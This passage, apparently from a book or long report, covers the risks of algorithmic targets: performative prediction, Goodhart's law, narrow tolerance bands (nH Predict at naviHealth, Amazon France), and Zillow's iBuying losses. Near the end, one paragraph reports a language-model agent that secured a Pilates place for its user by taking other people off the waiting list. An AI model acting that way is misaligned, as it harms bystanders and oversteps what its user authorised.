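Firms can also set targets using measures that help predict future performance. *The Interplay Between Forward-Looking Measures and Target Setting* studied a retail chain that scored store managers on how well they followed its customer service directives. The scores helped predict future sales, and the chain used them to set the next year's targets. Some evidence suggests the targets became more accurate. But this can create a second ratchet, since a manager who improves service this year gets a harder sales target the next.

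A company can also base each salesperson's target on the results of comparable colleagues. Aranda, Arellano and Dávila studied a large travel company and concluded that this works better than using only each person's own past results (summarised by IESE, 2015). Salespeople then have much less reason to hold back, because extra sales do not directly raise their own targets.

### A target that rises 1% a week

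The ratchet can also push people to do too much. Suppose the grocery chain's warehouse counts how many items each worker picks per hour and warns anyone who falls short of the target. To be safe, staff beat the target by 1% each week. The model then resets the target to the latest output, so the target keeps rising.

If the target starts at 100 items an hour and rises 1% a week, it reaches 100 × 1.01⁵², or about 168, after 52 weeks. Each worker then has about 21 seconds to pick an item instead of 36, although nobody decided to ask for 68% more work. The forecast has never been wrong by more than about 1%, so a report on its accuracy would show nothing unusual.

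How fast the target rises depends heavily on how far back the model's sales data goes. If staff beat their goal by 1% every month and the firm resets it each time to the previous month's output, the goal is 12.7% higher after a year. Under CCU's formula, if sales were steady beforehand, it is only about 1.5% higher, because sales from a year earlier get half the weight. The firm could also cap the yearly increase or fix the target for a stated period. Basing targets on colleagues' results would not stop the loop, because the average rises if everyone beats it by 1%.

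### Predictions that change what they predict

The warehouse target is a performative prediction, which means that people act on it and so change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default. The high rate then makes default more likely.

A model is called stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data gives the same model again. A stable forecast therefore stays accurate even after it affects people's behaviour. A model is called optimal if it has the lowest error of all available models when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

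Their example of a biased coin shows the difference between the stable model and the optimal one. Each coin has a visible mark, *X*, which is +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + *θX*, and training chooses *θ*. The true probability is ½ + *μX* + *εθX*, where *μ* is the real effect of the mark and *ε* is how far the outcome shifts towards the prediction. If the firm uses a model with a given *θ* and then retrains it, the new value is *μ* + *εθ*. The stable model has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *ε*), the value that retraining leaves unchanged. The optimal model has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*).

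With *μ* and *ε* both at 0.2, the stable value is 0.25. For coins marked +1, the model then predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often heads come up. At the optimal value, 0.33, it predicts 83%, but heads come up only 77% of the time. Despite this mismatch, the average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the stronger predictions push the coins further towards one side and make them easier to predict.

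A stable forecast does not necessarily have the lowest error, and an "optimal" one is optimal only with respect to the loss function, so neither is necessarily good for the firm or its staff. For example, a sales team might be able to sell 120 units a week but, fearing a higher target, always sell exactly what the target requires. A forecast of 90, used as the target, would then be perfectly accurate and stable, even though the firm loses 30 sales a week.

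Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes do not respond too strongly to the model. For a model that forecasts a single number and is trained on squared error, the second condition holds if raising the forecast by one unit changes the outcome by less than one unit. In the warehouse, raising the target by one unit raises output by 1.01 units, so the target keeps climbing. If output were instead 60 plus half the target, retraining would move the target from 100 to 110, then 115, and eventually to 120. Workers might reach 120 through better organisation or by skipping checks, and the forecast would be equally accurate in both cases.

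Firms can use methods that make retraining settle sooner, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, warns that some of them may increase bias, so smoother targets are not necessarily fairer.

### What gives way

Workers cannot pick 1% faster every week indefinitely. Eventually they miss the target or save time in other ways. A picker with 15 fewer seconds per item may stop checking use-by dates, lift boxes carelessly, or record items as picked before collecting them. The last makes the count wrong, but the first two reduce quality or safety without affecting it.

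Goodhart's law describes this problem. In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart proposed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The law is better known in a looser wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It concerns the link between a proxy and what it stands for, here the picking rate and good work. Before the warehouse had a target, a high picking rate may have been a good sign, because experienced workers were both fast and careful. Once people's jobs depend on the rate, careless workers can reach the target too, so a high rate no longer identifies good work.

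This problem differs from performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the number it predicts. When both occur, a forecast of the picking rate can become stable and accurate even though the rate no longer measures what it used to. Retraining cannot fix this if the data contain only the rate.

A sales target may hurt a different outcome from the one managers worry about. Chung and Narayandas (2017), in *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance*, studied a Swedish electronics chain that began to assess sales quotas daily instead of monthly. Managers worried that staff would push unsuitable products on customers, who would then return them. Returns fell compared with five stores that kept monthly quotas. But the quotas counted sales per hour and ignored margin, and even the best salespeople turned to quick sales of cheap products. Sales of high-margin products fell,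 which hurt profits.

Sales per hour rose 10% in the stores with daily quotas, but they also rose 9% in the comparison stores, so the change appears to have added only about one percentage point. Weaker salespeople benefited from a fresh start each morning, while some stronger ones gave up on days that began badly. The small overall gain is uncertain because the comparison covered only 26 salespeople for one month under the new plan.

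### Whether staff know the rule

A firm can avoid much of the ratchet effect if staff do not notice that working faster can raise their targets. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, ran an experiment with 1,294 new workers in a large warehouse. Some received bonuses based on a target speed that could rise if they worked faster. The researchers' model predicted that fully informed workers would slow down by at least 5.5%, but the actual reduction was 0.1%, too small to distinguish from chance. In a second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, the reduction was 1%.

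Most of the workers had not understood the incentive. In an online version with the same workforce, 19% mentioned the effect on future targets when they described the best strategy. Under a simplified scheme, 44% did.

For this reason, a firm might want to keep its rule obscure, and Abeler and colleagues argue that complexity can sometimes benefit workers too. But people who misunderstand the rule work harder than they would choose to if they understood it, and the firm's advantage may not last. At CCU, where the formula was public and staff had years to learn it, sales adjusted immediately when the goals changed. An obscure rule is also harder for managers to review. Publishing it lets staff point out errors, such as a target based on a week when a competitor was closed, and obliges the firm to choose a rule that works even when people understand it.

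Whether to tell staff each other's targets is a separate choice. Arnold, Artz and Tafkov (2024), in *The effect of target transparency on managers’ target setting decisions*, asked business students with work experience to set sales targets for a stronger and a weaker salesperson. When the salespeople would know each other's targets, the students set the targets closer together, especially if the two needed each other's help. If the two needed little help from each other, the students also set higher targets overall. A model that calculates each person's target separately does not account for how the targets will look side by side.

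### Who may adjust the target

Staff sometimes miss a target because of a flood or a late delivery, so many firms let managers adjust targets or pay afterwards. Thomas describes a survey of large American and European companies in which about 70% did this. Managers use this power more often to help staff than to penalise them. But managers who know they can correct a target later tend to set it higher and take less care over it.

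Staff can take part earlier, when the firm sets the target. They can add local knowledge, and they may feel more committed to a figure they helped to choose. But like the sales managers who push a forecast down, they have a reason to ask for a low target. In another survey that Thomas cites, 77% of Canadian and 86% of American business professionals said that people negotiated for easy targets at least occasionally. In Sawada and Taguchi's online experiment with 378 people, participants also misreported their performance more often when they had helped to set their goal.

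A reasonable compromise is to let staff challenge the inputs to a target, such as a missing delivery, but require someone outside their reporting line to approve any change. The firm should record each adjustment so it can spot recurring model errors or a manager who keeps making the same exception.

### The case for automated targets

Automation can reduce bargaining, favouritism and budget padding. At CCU, two people with the same sales could face different goals because they had different supervisors, and the formula ended that. Whether it helped depended on how supervisors had set goals before. The formula was gentler on staff whose supervisors had sharply raised goals after good results, but harsher on those with lenient supervisors.

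FM magazine's *How algorithms and human conversations can remove forecasts’ bias perception* (2021) describes two multinationals, a chemical company and an information technology company, that used model forecasts to check the figures from their business units. Units may hide a likely surplus early in the year to protect themselves against later problems. The chemical company began requiring units that disagreed with the model to explain why, and problems came to light earlier. Neither company let the model decide alone, and both kept the units' own forecasts because they contained local knowledge.

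People may also accept a figure from an algorithm more readily than one from a manager. In a study of 50 workers reported by UCLA Anderson Review, those who believed an algorithm had set their workload thought it fairer than those who believed a manager had. They were also about 16% more productive after the researchers accounted for differences between the groups. The sample was small, and workloads are not quite the same as targets.

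There is little direct evidence on targets set by algorithms. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) reports an online experiment with 508 people. Half acted as workers, who chose how much of 120 points to give up for a manager's benefit. Workers gave up about 11 fewer points when the manager had to fix the bonus threshold in advance, as an automated system requires, than when the manager could decide after seeing the result. They did not consider the advance threshold less fair. However, a person chose the threshold in both cases, so the experiment tested a rigid rule and not a model's judgement.

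*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, covering 1,405 legal cases handled by 95 analysts. An algorithm suggested completion dates for a randomly chosen subset of the cases. These non-binding dates raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points, from about 40%. Fines and appeals did not change, so the analysts do not seem to have become careless.

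For some analysts, the algorithm also assigned cases in place of managers. This lowered the share of cases finished on time by about 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. The suggested dates helped mainly where managers still assigned the cases. The agency set the dates once, so the experiment does not show how people respond when a model keeps resetting their targets based on their results.

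## Measuring staff against a model's prediction

A firm that judges staff against a forecast also has to choose a tolerance band. If the band is narrower than the model's usual error, the firm will penalise staff for the model's mistakes and for bad luck. One of the best-documented disputes over such a band concerns nH Predict, an American tool that predicts how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital.

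### How nH Predict works

The tool belongs to naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in May 2020. naviHealth manages care for Medicare Advantage plans, which are taxpayer-funded private alternatives to Medicare, the government's health insurance for older Americans. After a serious illness or injury, patients may need weeks of skilled nursing and therapy in a nursing home, and each extra day costs the insurer money.

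Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool in four 2023 articles for the health news site STAT, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The software finds similar people in a database of six million past patients and estimates the patient's length of stay and discharge date.

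The length of past stays is an imperfect measure of how much care people needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that a stay also depends on family support, the patient's home and what the patient can afford. In the data, a patient who left early because the money ran out looks like one who recovered quickly. The estimate is also based on an average, so people who are sicker than average will tend to need longer stays.

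Several former employees found the tool helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but objected to managers treating its estimate as a deadline.

### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

Frances Walter was an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. In 2019, a model called nH Predict estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. Medical notes from that June showed that she was in extreme pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, after she had spent her life savings on care, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

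Two days before the denial, according to records STAT obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. naviHealth told STAT that "the NaviHealth predict tool is not used to make coverage determinations" and that it serves as a guide to the care a patient may need. The director may have had other grounds, but the estimate was at least part of the stated case for ending payment.

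Her insurer, Security Health Plan, was a naviHealth client. The denial came before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth and before the staff targets that STAT later reported. Her case shows how a prediction can be used in a decision about a patient, but it is not evidence of the targets' effects.

### The targets for case managers

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that case managers had a 2022 target of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the days the tool projected. For 2023, the target was less than 1%. Monthly results in a staff presentation show that the case managers it covered met the target early in the year and missed it in the summer.

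Former employees said that staff risked discipline or dismissal for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one on length of stay. Missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, also contributed to her dismissal. She asked how a 1% target could allow for a patient who caught pneumonia in hospital.

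The company disputed this account. Its spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into the reasons if case managers missed the target, but would not apply it to an individual patient or judge an employee by it alone. UnitedHealth said it did not give staff incentives to use the tool to deny care.

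In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from its managers, UnitedHealth Group says its case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve a longer stay or refer the case to a medical director. Only a medical director, who is a physician, may refuse payment, and must do so on Medicare's criteria. The company had about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and 122 medical directors.

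Even on this account, coordinators use the prediction to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. The target may also affect which cases they refer. The case managers who recommend denials to the physicians are subject to the 1% target, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. A physician who reads the whole file can correct for that, but in 2021 a naviHealth supervisor told staff that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", according to internal messages that STAT saw. The company said it was unaware of such complaints and that it trains reviewers to read every document.

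### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

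The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, held staff to the 1% target, and disciplined and fired those who departed from its predictions. It cites STAT's article for the target and the discipline, so it does not independently confirm that reporting. It also alleges a "90% error rate", but that figure comes from the share of denials reversed on appeal, which does not measure the predictions' accuracy.

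In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the complaint's paragraphs on the target and the discipline. Each paragraph makes several claims, so a general denial does not show which ones the company disputes. Its spokesperson had acknowledged in 2023 that a 1% target existed in some form.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The staff targets may therefore become public as evidence at trial without the court ruling on whether they were fair to staff.

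The two sides then fought over what UnitedHealth had to disclose. The company argued that the performance measures for care coordinators were irrelevant, because coordinators cannot deny care. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed and called documents about the coordinators "directly relevant". She granted only part of what the plaintiffs wanted:

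| Subject | What UnitedHealth must hand over | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how it works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions; the names of its developers | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Staff | Records since November 2017 on the performance, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after hospital | Discipline records for all other naviHealth employees |
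| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and on the savings it expected | The overall value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
| Oversight | The work of its AI Review Board on nH Predict, the board's members, and government investigations into the tool | Internal investigations into other algorithms |

The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth began using the company and the tool together, the increase cannot be attributed to the predictions alone. Elkins said that whether UnitedHealth uses the tool to decide coverage is a question for later in the case.

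InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that UnitedHealth got an extension until 29 April to hand over the documents. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to be treated as a class action, and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, because at a hearing on 1 September the court gave the plaintiffs more time for expert evidence and told both sides to propose new deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026). No court has ruled on the 1% target or the threat of discipline, and the evidence for both is documents and interviews reported by STAT.

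### What a 1% band does

One per cent of Walter's 16.6 days is about four hours, and nobody could manage individual patients that precisely. If the insurer counts whole days, a 17-day stay is 2.4% over the prediction and a 16-day stay is 3.6% under, so every possible stay falls outside the 1% band. Even a 3% band would allow only a 17-day stay.

But the target in the document that STAT obtained, a variance of "<1% overall", was calculated across a case manager's patients. If the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could add up to just under 101 days. One patient could stay a week longer than predicted if the others left early enough to make up for it.

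Averaging therefore makes the target less absurd, but it also makes each patient's stay depend on the others'. Suppose one of the ten develops an infection and needs six more days. The case manager has one day to spare, so to meet the target, the other nine patients' stays must be cut by a total of five days. This gives the case manager a reason to hurry patients who have nothing to do with the infection.

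The total can also look good when patients are poorly served. The 2023 document counted "short stays", which include patients who soon go back to hospital. If the tool predicted 12 days for someone who returns to hospital after two, the relapse would improve the score and give the case manager ten days to use for other patients. And if one patient leaves ten days too early and another stays ten days too long, the average is exactly on target.

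The more patients the firm counts together, the less the result depends on luck. Suppose the predictions average ten days and are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of five days. If the stays are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of patients, while the 1% allowance grows in direct proportion to the number of patients.

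| Patients counted together | Days allowed over the prediction | Standard deviation of the total, in days | Chance of exceeding the allowance by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 1 | 16 | 47% |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 158 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2% |

The five days are an assumption, because naviHealth has not published any study of the tool's accuracy. With a smaller error, the chances would fall faster. For one person's caseload, the chance of missing a 1% target by luck is close to 50% unless the predictions are extremely accurate. A case manager whom STAT observed had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in a recent week. With either caseload, that chance would be about 45%.

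So the disagreement about who the target applied to matters more than the 1% figure. If it applied across 10,000 patients, as the company described, a total more than 1% over the prediction would rarely be luck and would be worth investigating, though the cause might still be a model that underestimates what patients need. If it was part of one person's performance goals, as STAT found, meeting it would depend mostly on which patients that person happened to get.

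If case managers move discharges towards the predicted dates, the tool will look more accurate because the target has made stays match the forecast. This is another case of performative prediction, and a firm that cited the improved accuracy to justify a narrower band would be mistaking the effect of its own pressure on case managers for evidence that the tool predicts better.

### Warnings by chance

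A wider band does not help much if the target is set at the wrong level. Suppose the grocery chain sets each of its 400 store managers a monthly sales target at the median of the forecast, and warns anyone who misses it in all three months of a quarter. If the forecasts are right and nobody's work has changed, each manager has a 50% chance of missing the target each month and a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of missing it all three times. About 50 of the 400 managers will therefore get an undeserved warning every quarter.

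If the chain sets the targets at the 30% quantile instead, the chance of three misses falls to 0.3³, or 2.7%, and the chain warns roughly 11 managers each quarter. Over a year, about 166 managers would get at least one undeserved warning with the median target and about 41 with the 30% target. If the chain also counts three misses in a row that run across the end of a quarter, it would warn 58% of managers within a year with the median target.

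These figures assume that one month's miss does not make the next more likely. In practice it often does, because factors missing from the model, such as roadworks outside a store, tend to last. Suppose the forecasts are right for the chain as a whole but too high for half the stores, which miss 70% of the time, and too low for the other half, which miss 30% of the time. The overall miss rate is still 50%, but the chain now warns about 74 managers a quarter. About 69 of them run stores where the forecast is too high, and those managers are likely to be warned again.

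Lower targets also catch fewer managers whose work really has got worse. Suppose 20 of the 400 managers have become careless enough to miss the median target 80% of the time, and sales follow a bell curve. With median targets, the chain will warn roughly 10 of them and 48 managers who have done nothing wrong. With targets at the 30% quantile, it will warn roughly 5 of the careless managers and 10 of the others. Most warnings are undeserved under either rule, so the chain should look into each case before putting anything on a manager's record.

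### Amazon France Logistique

A firm can also measure people against a fixed norm that no model predicted, and the same problem with narrow bands arises. Amazon France Logistique runs Amazon's large warehouses in France, where workers use handheld scanners that record each task as they do it. In December 2023, the CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined the company €32 million, partly over three indicators that it calculated from the scanners:

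- The "Stow Machine Gun" flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that haste leads to mistakes.
- "Idle time" flagged any scanner that was inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The indicators could flag a worker for going too fast or for stopping for a minute. The CNIL objected that measuring interruptions this precisely could force workers to justify every break. It also found it excessive to keep all the data and resulting statistics on every worker, including temporary staff, for 31 days. The fine also covered other failings, such as poor information for temporary workers and weaknesses in video surveillance.

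The CNIL accepted that the demands of Amazon's business could justify using scanners to manage the work. It objected to how detailed the data was and how long the company kept it. A supervisor may need to know immediately that a worker is stuck, but that does not require keeping a month of records of one-minute pauses. Amazon called the conclusions factually incorrect and reserved the right to appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. That court can reduce or cancel such a fine, so a later ruling may have changed the figure.

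### Checks before a prediction counts against anyone

A firm should not penalise anyone merely for departing from a prediction. The person may have done poor work, the case may have been unusual or the model may have been wrong, and no one can tell which from the number alone. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's stay, but that it may not end payment on the prediction alone and a clinician must first reassess the patient. Likewise, someone should look at an employee's work before the firm draws a conclusion.

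The firm might reasonably worry that without a penalty, staff will ignore the model, because for decades some nursing homes increased their profits by keeping patients longer than necessary. One former case manager supported using the algorithm because most patients want to go home, where the risk of infection is lower. Instead of penalizing staff, the firm can review samples of long and short stays to find patients who were kept too long or discharged too soon. It can also track outcomes after discharge, such as falls and returns to hospital, which a length-of-stay target doesn't measure.

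Before setting a band, the firm should compare it with the model's error on cases outside its training data. To cut false warnings about bread sales from 31% of days to 5%, the grocery chain would have to widen its band from 20 loaves to about 66. It could instead keep the 20-loaf band and judge average daily sales over a longer period. If the days are independent, the average shortfall exceeds 20 loaves in about 9% of weeks and in fewer than 1% of four-week periods.

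The firm should also measure the model's error separately for each kind of case staff handle. A model that is right on average may be badly wrong for stroke patients or for shops near a stadium, and the staff who handle those cases will look like poor performers. If the firm does not know the model's error for a group of cases, it has no basis for setting a band for the staff who handle them.

Finally, when staff depart from the model's prediction for a good reason, the firm should record that reason at the time. To keep this quick, a case manager could choose from a short list, such as a new infection or an unsafe home, and write a sentence if nothing fits. Someone whose performance does not depend on the same target should read the entries. The firm should not demand a reason for every small difference, or it will recreate the problem that the CNIL found in Amazon's warehouses.

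Without such a record, a firm may not be able to find out later how it treated its own staff. In a sworn statement attached to UnitedHealth Group's filing, one of its personnel directors said that the company's codes for a dismissal may record only whether it was "voluntary" or "involuntary", and that managers' notes are not part of the file. She estimated that collecting the files of naviHealth's 2,300 current clinicians would take at least 2,300 hours, and that the search might still not show why someone had lost their job. Recording why stays differ from the model's prediction would also help to improve the model. If case managers keep extending stays because of infections, the firm should add infections to the model before it retrains the case managers.

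## Why automated decisions surprise the firms that delegate them

Even if a firm chooses its loss function carefully and sets fair targets and tolerance bands, its model may make decisions that nobody expected. This tends to happen when conditions change after training, when the firm acts on the estimates that happen to be most wrong, when several models react to each other, or when nobody states a goal and the model's defaults determine it. In each case the software may be working as its makers intended, so no error message appears. Clark (2026) says in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?* that language-model agents also go wrong silently where other software would crash. Clark cites the consultancy McKinsey's finding that 40% of companies with revenue of at least $1 billion use agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier.

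### Conditions that change after training

A model learns from one period and makes predictions about a later one. Suppose a company estimates house values from sales that closed three months ago. If prices are rising 1.5% a month, a house worth $300,000 today would have sold for about $287,000 then, so the estimate is about $13,000 too low. The company may notice this and add 4.6% to every estimate. If prices then stop rising, its estimate for the same house becomes about $14,000 too high, although nobody has changed the model.

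Random errors largely cancel out over many houses, but a change in the market makes every estimate wrong in the same direction. Suppose the company owns 1,000 houses worth $300,000 each, and its estimates have a standard error of $20,000. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is only about $630,000. If the market falls by 5%, the company loses $15 million. Buying more houses does not protect against a falling market, and testing on past data reveals little about the risk unless the data include an earlier fall.

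### Acting on noisy estimates

Random errors also do damage if someone else decides which of them the company acts on. Suppose the company offers to buy any house at its own estimate of the value. The estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000. Owners know what their houses are worth and sell only if the offer is higher, so the company buys half the houses it bids for and overpays for every one.

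The company overpays by an average of about $16,000 a house. This is the mean of the upper half of the bell curve, which is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors. A report on all the company's estimates would show an average error of zero, because it would include the houses that owners refused to sell.

The company can offer less or more than its estimate:

| Offer | Owners who sell | Average overpayment per house | Total overpayment per 100 offers |
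|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate minus $20,000 | 16% | $10,500 | $0.17 million |
| Estimate | 50% | $16,000 | $0.80 million |
| Estimate plus $21,000 | 85% | $26,400 | $2.25 million |

Adding $21,000, or 7%, to the offer on a $300,000 house gets the company 71% more houses and almost triples its losses. A manager who watched only the number of purchases would consider this a success. Lowering the offer by $20,000 still leaves a loss, because the only owners who accept are those whose houses the company has overvalued by more than $20,000.

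However much the company discounts its offers, it can make a profit only if owners will accept less than the true value in return for a quick sale. If every owner would take $15,000 below the true value, the company could offer $20,000 less than its estimates, buy 40% of the houses and pay an average of about $700 less than they are worth.

Competition raises the average overpayment to about $18,000 if a rival makes its own equally noisy estimates and owners take the higher offer. Economists call this the winner's curse.

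A firm can make the same mistake without any sellers when it picks the best-looking option from a list. Suppose ten bread promotions are equally profitable, and the grocery chain estimates the profit from each with a standard error of £1,000. The highest of the ten estimates will be about £1,500 too high on average. The chain will probably be disappointed by the promotion it picks and may wrongly blame the stores for running it badly. It can reduce the overestimate by moving each estimate towards the average for similar promotions, moving the least certain estimates furthest.

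### Models that react to each other

Two sensible pricing rules can produce an absurd price when they react to each other. Suppose two online shops sell the same lamp. The first always prices it 1% below the second. The second has better reviews and always prices it 5% above the first. Each time both shops update in turn, their prices rise by about 4% (0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04). With one round of updates a day, prices double in 18 days and reach ten times their starting level in two months. Neither shop would discover this by testing its rule against a competitor's price that stayed fixed.

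Models inside one firm can interact in less obvious ways when one changes the data another uses. The grocery chain might add a model that cuts the price of unsold bread each evening until it sells out. If 350 customers want a loaf at full price and 400 loaves arrive, the store sells the other 50 cheaply and its tills record 400 sales. The demand model then forecasts 400 for the next day. Without the discounts, the tills would have recorded 350 sales and the next order would have been smaller. Instead, the chain gives up its margin on 50 loaves every day, while its reports show an accurate forecast and no waste.

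### Goals that nobody stated

Suppose a model plans staff rotas and its only goal is to minimise cost. One rota costs £10,000 and gives everyone a week's notice of their shifts. Another costs £9,999 and gives only a day's notice. The model picks the second rota to save £1, because nobody assigned a value to notice. A human planner would probably have rejected that rota without being told to. The more rotas a model compares, the more likely it is to find one that is slightly cheaper and much worse for the staff.

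Language-model agents are different because training has given them habits and priorities, including some that the vendor chose. Agents rely on these when an instruction is incomplete, but not always as the user would wish. Clark describes an agent in Australia that got its user a place in a Pilates class by taking other people off the waiting list. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the gym's software allowed this. The user had probably not thought to forbid it.

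### Zillow Offers

Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 by buying houses at prices that relied on its own algorithms. Jaeger's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), a lawsuit by investors against the company and three executives, describes the events in detail. The dates, purchases and losses are largely public record. But the account of what managers were thinking is an allegation based on press reports and unnamed former employees, and no court had tested it when the investors filed the complaint.

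Zillow had made its money from advertising and referral fees. In April 2018 it announced it would also buy houses, repair them and quickly resell them, a business the industry calls iBuying, short for "instant buying". Richard Barton, a co-founder who returned as chief executive in February 2019, set a goal of buying 5,000 houses a month within about five years. By the end of 2019 the service, Zillow Offers, operated in 22 local markets and brought in about half of Zillow's revenue. The company paused purchases early in the pandemic, then began to expand again.

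| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| January to March | Zillow buys 1,856 houses, fewer than it had planned |
| April to June | It buys 3,805 houses |
| July to September | It buys 9,680 houses |
| 18 October | It stops signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations |
| 1 November | News outlets report an analysis by KeyBanc Capital Markets, which found that most of Zillow's houses were worth less than it had paid |
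| 2 November | Zillow announces that it will close Zillow Offers and cut about 25% of its workforce |
| 3 November | Its shares fall by about a quarter |

On 2 November Zillow also reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million and said it expected a further reduction of $240 million to $265 million, for a total of $544 million to $569 million. The first write-down averaged about $31,000 per house across roughly 9,700 houses, and Zillow had already agreed to buy about the same number again. Zillow said it had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough to make the business safe.

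### Whether Zillow trusted its algorithm too much

Jaeger's complaint alleges that in early 2021 Zillow's managers concluded that the algorithm had not kept up with rising house prices, so its offers were too low for Zillow to meet its purchase targets. A senior vice-president called the situation "code red", and Zillow was falling behind Opendoor, its main rival. This account is nearly the opposite of the usual reading of the case, which is that Zillow put too much faith in an algorithm.

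The managers allegedly responded with a plan that employees called "Project Ketchup", a pun on catching up. Zillow coded automatic increases into its pricing system, one of which could add up to 7% to an offer. Some employees objected that the company was paying too much. According to the complaint, managers mostly left these concerns unaddressed or replied that the model was "working as intended".

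The managers may have been right at first that the algorithm's estimates were too low. In the house-buying example, estimates that lag the market by $13,000 cut the share of owners who sell from 50% to about 26%. But purchases would also fall if Zillow's estimates were accurate and its rivals were overpaying. Managers can't tell from a missed purchase target which explanation is correct, and only low estimates would be a reason to bid more.

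A rise in purchases is equally ambiguous, because owners accept more offers both when a company corrects estimates that were too low and when it pays too much. In its August 2021 letter to shareholders, Zillow credited its record purchases partly to better pricing models. The investors allege that the real cause was the increases added to the models' prices.

If the allegations are true, Zillow's managers systematically overruled the algorithm and let a target for the number of houses influence the estimate of each house's value. This would be a serious case of confusing forecasts with targets.

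Even on the investors' account, however, the algorithm misjudged the market in early 2021. Owners also chose which offers to accept, so Zillow would have overpaid for some houses even without the increases. Both sides have a motive for their version. The investors need to show that executives misled them about why purchases were rising, and a company would rather blame an unpredictable market than its own pricing. The best way to separate the causes would be to compare the algorithm's original estimates for the houses Zillow bought with their resale prices.

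The complaint also describes a trade-off over repairs that went wrong. Zillow deducted the expected cost of repairs from each offer, so lower repair estimates made its offers more attractive. In spring 2021, it allegedly planned less work on each house and paid contractors less for it. Contractors began to refuse the jobs, and houses stood empty until they could be repaired. Each house cost about $225 a day to hold, according to a Business Insider report quoted in the complaint. At that rate, a 71-day delay costs about as much as the $16,000 average overpayment in the example. Zillow would have needed to predict how its contractors would react as well as how house prices would move.

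### Andon Market

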